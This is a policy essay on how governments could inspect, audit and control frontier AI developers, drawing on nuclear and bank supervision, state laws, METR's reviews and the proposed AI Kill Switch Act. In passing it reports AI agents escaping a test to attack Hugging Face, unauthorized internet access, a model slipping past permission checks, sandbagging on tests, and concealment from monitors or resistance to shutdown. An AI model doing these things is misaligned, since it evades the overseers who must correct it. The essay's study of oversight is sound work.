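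The Cold War comparison supports Sanders on one point, since the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other and still accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. But inspectors could count the missiles they found, and a hidden missile could not be copied. A joint AI ban could rely on counting chips but not copies of a model, which is a good reason to agree on the ban before either side has trained a model it would cover.

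A joint ban would also have to cover secret government projects. China would want assurance that no American military data center was training a prohibited system, and the Pentagon would want the same assurance about China. Each might refuse inspections even if it had nothing to hide. Power records, satellite images and chip sales could reduce the uncertainty without inspections, at least for large sites. Barnett suggests that the two governments begin by telling each other where their main AI data centers are and how capable their companies' internal models have become. The locations are easier to exchange, since each side can already see many of the other's buildings from space.

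## Safety inspectors and auditors

Licenses, suspension orders and bans all depend on someone outside an AI company knowing what happens inside it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents ran code at Hugging Face for about nine days before OpenAI realized it, and no US official had a standing right to inspect the tests. Inspectors, auditors and outside evaluators could provide this information. They differ in who pays them, what they can demand and what happens after a bad finding.

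| | Who pays | What they can demand | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | The government, often out of fees it charges the industry | Entry, records and answers, as a legal right | An order, a fine or the loss of a license |
| Auditor | Usually the company under review | Whatever the contract or a statute provides, to check the company against a standard | An unfavorable report, which a board, a customer or a regulator may act on |
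| Outside evaluator | Donors, a government or sometimes the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Publication, as far as the agreement allows |

The testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, work for the government, but in the table's terms they are evaluators, because they see a model when its developer has agreed to show it. The department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be paid by the developer, but they would be closer to inspectors, because they could read unredacted records at any time and their referral could lead to a suspension.

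### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long posted at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They work there full time, and the commission normally moves them within seven years. The plant's owner must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff must not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

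Resident inspectors walk through the nuclear plant, watch operators in the control room and read the plant's own list of faults. Specialists from a regional office inspect areas such as fire protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades findings by their importance to safety, from green for the least serious to red for the most serious. A worse grade brings more inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down.

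These powers did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the cooling water. Acid deposits had built up for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. In late 2001 NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for checks by December 31, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had made that decision largely to spare the owner expense. The owner had also misled the NRC about earlier checks, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

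The resident inspectors had all the access they needed but missed a slow, familiar problem, and their superiors then hesitated to impose an expensive shutdown on incomplete evidence. Officials who wanted to delay the release of a major AI model would face similar pressure, which is a reason to write down in advance which findings would stop a project.

### Examiners inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, bases teams of examiners inside the largest ones. By law they can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They can't check every loan, so they study how the bank measures and limits its own risks, then sample files to see whether it follows its rules. They then give management a list of problems to fix. Most of this stays confidential, but a bank that ignores the list can face fines or limits on its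 business.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades made in London, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the unit responsible had broken its risk limits more than 300 times in the first four months of the year. In January the bank had adopted a new risk model that cut the unit's reported risk by about half. The OCC received notices of the breaches and of the new model but did not follow them up. An examiner who relies on a company's own measurements can miss a danger when the company changes how it measures. An AI developer could hide a danger from inspectors in the same way, without meaning to, by replacing a safety test with an easier one.

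Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for a different reason. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had found many of its weaknesses but had been slow to turn warnings into penalties, and 31 of their findings were still open when it collapsed.

### What an inspector at an AI developer would examine

An inspector could learn a lot from a developer's records, but answering some questions requires access to the model or to the people who work with it.

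| Subject | What records can show | What takes access to the model or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans and compute | The planned size of each run, the chips reserved for it and the operations logged | What an unlabeled run was for |
| Test results | Scores, dates, model versions, and tests that the model failed or staff abandoned | Whether the model underperformed on purpose |
| Security of the weights | Who may copy them, and who has | Whether a skilled intruder could get them out |
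| Internal use of unreleased models | Which teams use them, for what, and with what permissions | Whether the monitors would catch a model that misbehaved |
| Incident logs | What happened, and how long staff took to respond | Incidents that nobody wrote down |

Records are most useful when an inspector compares them with one another. Suppose a developer's log lists a single training run of 10²⁵ operations on 20,000 H100 chips, which the developer had reserved for 60 days. At roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, the chips could have done about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The inspector should ask what accounts for the other three-quarters. The explanation may be innocent, such as a faulty network or many small experiments, but the developer should be able to show which it was.

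One reported pass on a safety test means little without a list of all the attempts. A model that fails the test half the time has about a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Companies could easily hand over the list, but they seldom publish it.

Records would also have shown that OpenAI ran the tests with its monitors of the models' reasoning switched off, which was one of the faults behind the Hugging Face attack. Only an experiment can show whether such monitors work when they are on. An October 22 entry in METR's *Updates* describes one, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

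Interviews can reveal early warnings. An inspector who regularly talked to OpenAI's staff might have heard about the unauthorized activity that some of them saw in May, though those employees would have had to realize it was worth mentioning.

Developers have already given outsiders the deeper kind of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all voluntarily let the evaluator use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

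### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

States have gone further than Congress, though mostly by requiring developers to produce documents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

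SB 53 does not require audits or let officials enter a developer's offices or test its models. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required an audit every year. Under SB 53, a state employee who doubts a company's summary can ask questions, and the attorney general can sue over a false statement, but only after someone discovers that it is false.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting for proof leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, which later policies can draw on. The state's role is to verify what they disclose. The report supports this approach but finds that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and fuller information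 about serious incidents. It also urges the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Basic choices still open include how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

On this account, California has so far relied more on trusting companies' claims than on verifying them. That is a reasonable way to begin, since companies must make claims before anyone can verify them, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a human-level model was safe to use.

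SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, cuts the time for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours and creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services. The department is a promising choice because its staff already examine banks, but the new office will mostly have to rely on what developers send it, which is not how the department supervises banks.

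### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the government's AI task force announced dates that it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

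- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines that do exist are in an odd order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. The companies are also writing the standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met every requirement of a very weak standard.

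The scheme resembles American accounting rules, which also rely on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. After the Enron scandal, Congress also created a public board that inspects accounting firms and can punish them, but the Accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter requirements, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

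Accountants also have an agreed way to measure profit, but nobody has one for measuring whether a model might escape its developer's control. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish their evidence. Audits of the Accord may therefore work best on narrow matters, such as whether a company kept its monitors switched on, and reveal least about the danger of greatest concern, a model escaping control.

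### A test case: METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is the most thorough outside review of an AI company so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which the team used mostly to analyze data.

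Anthropic showed METR's team benchmark scores for unreleased models, how much compute it used for different kinds of training, and forecasts for a future model. The team also saw staffing figures and employee surveys and held about 15 interviews. Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore worked mostly from records and interviews, and Anthropic had made many of the measurements itself.

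The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Counting models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

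Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic used its right to redact nonpublic information on most of the key evidence. METR reports that the company said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the missing parts include the team's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speedup to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

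The review still corrected the public record. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that the private text included the statement "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is almost 2, but someone reading the public statement could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

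METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy describes progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

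In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research and causing a catastrophe. The company had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions, and it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but it expected Anthropic to publish a corrected report. An inspector with the same finding could have required a new survey by a set date, or limited internal use of the model until the results came in.

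Evaluators' access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. The team's six members use company hardware and work in company offices, and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The terms are close to those of the NRC's resident inspectors, except that a nuclear plant's owner can't end the arrangement.

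### Finding enough qualified people

Few people can judge a frontier model, and most of them work for companies that build one. But inspection may not require many people. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, slightly more than two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant would work in the same period. Placing a team of six at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take 36 people. Even teams as large as the OCC's at JPMorgan would take only about 390 people in total.

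Pay is a harder problem, because the normal federal scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. Congress already lets the bank regulators set their own salaries and cover them with fees on banks, and it could do the same for AI inspectors. Not every inspector needs to be a leading researcher. Good security engineers and accountants can check chip logs, access permissions and incident reports, and they are much easier to hire. Desai makes a similar point, that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each know things the others don't.

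Keeping good people may be harder than finding them. Among those who worked on the Carnegie report, Ziosi lists a contributor who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser now at OpenAI, and another person who has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The accounting firm EY approved the books of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade before 2020, when €1.9 billion of Wirecard's supposed cash turned out not to exist. AI companies have the same incentive to choose lenient auditors, and they will be choosing from a young industry in which few auditors have established reputations.

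The best-tested remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had hired their own pollution auditors until the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut emissions. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a model, so repeat checks would be less conclusive for AI. Random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy, and six companies could set them up without a law.

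METR avoids part of the problem because it does not charge the companies, and in August it announced funding commitments of about $71 million. But it still depends on the companies for access to their models. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided this access and let it use the models for free. An evaluator that published something damaging might lose that access.

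### Inspectors who grow close to the company

Friendships and shared habits of thought can also weaken evaluators' independence. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because such ties would often disqualify an accountant. The article also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. It therefore rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors.

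The objection about authority is correct, and only a law can answer it. The objection about ties is also fair, but legal powers would not remove it, because bank supervisors have such powers and still have the same weakness. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision, which found that examiners were often too deferential to the banks they worked in. Inspectors who spend years in a company's offices depend on its staff for information and tend to adopt their view of what is normal. At an AI company, a newcomer might be alarmed by things employees see every week, such as a model slipping past a permission check.

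Regularly moving inspectors to different companies helps keep them independent, though some of their knowledge is lost. The NRC's seven-year limit would be far too long for AI, because much of what an inspector learns about a company's systems may be out of date within two years. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI would discourage inspectors from using their position to win a job at a company they inspect, but it would also make inspectors harder to hire. Cotra also suggests publishing enough evidence for other scientists to judge whether an evaluator did a good job.

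### Trade secrets

Most of all, companies resist publishing the evidence, and not only for selfish reasons. If a document explains how Anthropic doubled its pace, a competitor or foreign government could use it to speed up too. Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

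Bank examiners can see all of a bank's records, but federal rules bar them from disclosing what they see. An AI inspector could likewise read the full version of METR's assessment, or the private risk report, and tell the public only whether the company had crossed a threshold. If inspectors work on the company's own computers, as METR now does at Anthropic, less confidential information leaves the company.

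When inspections are confidential and officials see the evidence but do nothing, nobody outside can tell whether they were right. The public learned of the unresolved findings about Silicon Valley Bank only after it collapsed. A sensible rule would let a company redact technical methods, but not the results of safety tests or the fact that it had crossed a threshold. Officials, rather than the company, would settle disputes over what counts as a method. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have hidden how it sped up its research, but not that its central estimate of the speedup was just below two.

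### Models that change faster than reports

METR's review of the August risk report covers models that existed on July 15 but was published on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released newer models. If the pace of progress has doubled, 16 weeks now bring as much change as 32 weeks did before. A yearly audit of a particular model would mostly describe a product that customers no longer use.

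Inspectors can partly keep up with new models by examining what changes more slowly. A developer may replace its best model every two months, but its rules on who can copy the weights, how it isolates tests and who reads the monitors' alerts can last for years. Some auditors are also starting to audit more often. Desai describes a new certificate for AI agents that requires technical tests every quarter.

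Even quarterly reports can be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than seven weeks after their first unauthorized internet access. A resident inspector who read OpenAI's incident log each morning could have asked about that first access, if someone at the company had logged it.

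## Political oversight and the courts

An inspector who finds a dangerous model rarely has the power to stop it. Someone with legal authority has to decide whether a developer may build or release a human-level model, and someone else should be able to overturn that decision. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary made the decision, and Anthropic had no clear way to appeal it.

### Four possible decision makers

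| Decision maker | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Hours | Depends on advisers | Voters, Congress and the courts, usually after the event | High: one person can reward allies, punish critics and act in secret |
| Cabinet department | Days for an order, months for a rule | Permanent staff, often spread over many subjects | The president can dismiss its head, and Congress can question officials and cut the budget | Fairly high, because its head depends on the president |
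| Independent commission | Weeks or months, faster in emergencies | Specialist staff | Weak, because members have fixed terms and never face voters | Lower for political favors, higher for influence by the industry |
| Congress | Months or years | Little of its own | Members vote in public and face elections | Lobbying and donations, though many people have to agree |

A president is the best person to act in an emergency, such as a model attacking hospitals, but the worst to decide which company's model goes on sale first. A department's staff know more, but the president can fire the secretary who runs it, so a company that has offended the president can't expect much protection from the secretary.

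An independent commission is meant to make it harder for a president to use regulation to hurt a particular company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party, so a president would need three votes. This works only if the president can't fire members for their votes, and that protection has weakened. In 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC member, and the Supreme Court let dismissals at two other agencies take effect while the officials sued.

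Congress can pass a law about a single product, but a president can delay its enforcement even after the courts uphold it, as happened with TikTok. An April 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a sale.

Congress should probably decide whether anyone may build a human-level model and how much risk is acceptable, since unelected officials have no special competence in choices that affect everybody. A commission could apply that standard to each model, and a cabinet secretary could issue temporary emergency orders.

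### The Super Intelligence Force and its rivals

The United States is far from that arrangement. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's term for all AI. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

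The force adopted its charter on October 15 and has until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

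That week the leaders also told AI companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. The force seems to have no legal powers of its own, but its members run agencies that do. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving customers, and the Pentagon can cancel contracts. A national security memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Waivers last a year at most. A developer that depends on federal business therefore has reason to obey the force even if the law doesn't require it.

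The force is closer to presidential control than to independence, although Ferguson's agency is formally an independent commission. The Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose would be a cabinet department with the specialist staff that the force lacks, but the president would choose its head. Of the American plans so far, Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 outline came closest to a commission, with an independent body and conflict-of-interest rules.

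### Secret control and the fear of retaliation

The Center for American Progress argues that no president should have sole control over releases, especially in secret. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could block one company's model and allow the release of a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. The think tank presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that any has happened, but outsiders cannot rule them out while the release framework is unpublished.

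Its main evidence that officials might abuse such power is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation intended for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day later. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that they were likely unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

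The dispute shows that officials were willing to use a national security power against an American AI company that had refused their terms. Other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a "voluntary" request was risky. The dispute does not show that the June order was also retaliation. The June case began with Amazon's report of a jailbreak. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, to hold back GPT-5.6. The promises Anthropic published when its models returned were about safeguards and testing. Officials continuing the February quarrel would probably have asked for something about military use.

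Still, OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got a threat of prosecution with 90 minutes' notice. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. On the public evidence, retaliation is possible but not the most likely explanation. Secrecy also hurts honest officials, because they can't prove that they would have treated another company the same way. The new reporting system won't reassure Anthropic much either. Michael, who will build it, publicly argued the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

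### Companies that write the rules

The opposite worry is that officials will be too friendly to the companies. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it and uses the rules against competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines from 1938 until deregulation in 1978, let no new major carrier onto the main routes in that time.

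David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which implies that it wants rules that would hurt smaller companies. Amodei has replied that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also points out that Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heavier duties.

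The reply is good for SB 53 but weaker for a license, because a small customer today could be a competitor next year, and a slow or expensive application would protect Anthropic from it. But Anthropic's motives don't determine whether a rule is good. A rule can suit the company and also keep the public safe, as fire codes suit big hotels. More useful questions are how long a capable newcomer would need to get a license and who would decide on the application.

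There is better evidence of capture in the voluntary arrangements that the administration prefers. The companies that signed the September accord are writing the standards that their own auditors will check, and large developers have read a release framework that the public hasn't. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that part of the task force's purpose is to guard against too much regulation. None of this proves favoritism, but it is a reason for both Sacks and the Center for American Progress, who agree on little else, to want officials and companies to settle terms in public.

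### Five checks on an order

Most proposals for controlling this power combine five checks. The simplest is a published standard. With one, companies know in advance what could get a model suspended, and outsiders can compare how officials treat different companies. Officials can publish the standard without revealing the test questions.

Written reasons matter because American courts have, since the 1940s, judged an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could not have defended the June letter in court with an explanation it first gave to Congress in July. If part of the evidence is secret, officials can put it in a classified annex for the judges.

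A time limit makes officials justify continuing an order that would otherwise last until somebody persuaded them to end it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has limits of 45 and 90 days. Officials could renew an order repeatedly, so each renewal should require new evidence.

Court review lets a judge outside the executive branch overturn the decision. Congress would have to provide for it explicitly, because the export control act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the authority the act grants, but those claims are harder to win.

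Congressional override is the weakest of the five in practice. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own; it has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. Congress could avoid the problem by making orders expire unless it votes to extend them. But if Congress deadlocked, a dangerous model would go back on sale. That risk is tolerable for an order that has already lasted six months, because by then officials should have used the ordinary licensing process or persuaded Congress.

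### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that contains some of these checks, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices, if the operator sells access to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The operator would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days.

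The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents are:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
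- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order has to be proportionate, so the secretary could restrict some accounts and leave the rest of the service running. The company must preserve the weights and operating data, tell users, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check, inspecting the site if necessary. The secretary must send Congress a report, though the bill sets no deadline for it. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20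 million a day.

This power is narrower than the sponsors' announcement suggests. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text allows them only after something has gone wrong. A dangerous ability that testers discover before release would not be enough for an order. The Fable 5 jailbreak, in which researchers got the model to do what they asked, probably would not be enough either.

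The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible when a model misbehaves inside a sealed test environment, since punishing such results would discourage testing, but the Hugging Face attack began in a test and the agents got out. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when they did. OpenAI could answer that the testing was still structured, and that most of the agents were copies of a research model it had never offered to anyone. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that limits the exclusion to incidents that stay inside the test environment.

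The bill has a published standard and court review, but it does not require the secretary to give the company written reasons, and its orders have no expiry date. It gives Congress a report but no power to override an order. The FRONTIER Act is better on reasons and time limits. The Kill Switch Act is better on graduated measures, since it provides for officials to consider slowing a model or switching customers to an earlier version before they turn anything off.

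### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

Even a carefully drafted law could fail in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat model licensing and secrecy rules for AI research. Scher also worked on the draft treaty against superintelligence, so the paper is not neutral, but it openly discusses the weaknesses of both policies.

The First Amendment sometimes protects software as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. Judges sided with him because researchers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, though the ruling does not bind courts today. An appeals court distinguished source code from object code, which only a machine reads. Mark and Scher conclude that the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected, since engineers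 write and discuss them, but that the weights are probably not, since nobody sets their individual values to express an opinion.

That is probably right, though the distinction is less clear than it seems. Some researchers study weights to learn how models work, and people who publish open weights often do so for that purpose. Users also have their own claim, because the First Amendment protects people who want to write with a model's help or read its output. A law's defenders should therefore assume that a court will apply the First Amendment and will have to decide how strictly to apply it.

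How strictly courts review an AI law under the First Amendment depends on what the law targets. If it restricts particular subjects, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test that most laws fail. If it regulates how a system works, whatever the subject, it needs only a substantial relation to an important government interest. A ban on models explaining how to make a pathogen looks like a restriction on a subject, while a requirement that they obey a shutdown command does not. The government could win even under the stricter test. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that an attack was near. The court's 2025 TikTok ruling also helps the government. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used the easier test, and accepted officials'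 prediction of what China might do with users' data.

Mark and Scher warned that loss of control might be too abstract for some courts, and wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. A government lawyer can now cite the incidents of 2026, in which models broke into real companies, though these don't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

Courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak, so if AI counts as speech, a licensing law would need to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, give applicants access to a court, and make the government justify any refusal. The last requirement could weaken the main advantage of licensing, which is that the developer has to make the case for safety. Courts might uphold a statute that required the developer to submit evidence but left officials to prove in court that the evidence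 falls short.

Courts are much more likely to strike down secrecy rules for research papers. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers and lost. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing the government to block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. A paper on training models more cheaply is harder to suppress than a bomb design, since its harm depends on what many other people later do with it. A law that classified only a short list of methods might survive a court challenge, but a general ban on publishing AI research almost certainly would not.

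### How much power Congress can give an agency

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts rarely find that Congress has failed to provide one, and the Supreme Court rejected another challenge on this ground in June 2025. Developers have a better chance arguing that Congress never gave the agency the power it is using. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency that wants to decide a question of great economic or political importance needs clear authorization from Congress. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

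Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models. The law behind Biden's 2023 order, the Defense Production Act, is meant to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep products off the market. The export control act used in June is a closer fit, but Congress did not mention AI models on American servers in that law either when it passed it in 2018. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. A court that read the export act the same way might not let Commerce use it to take a product away from American customers.

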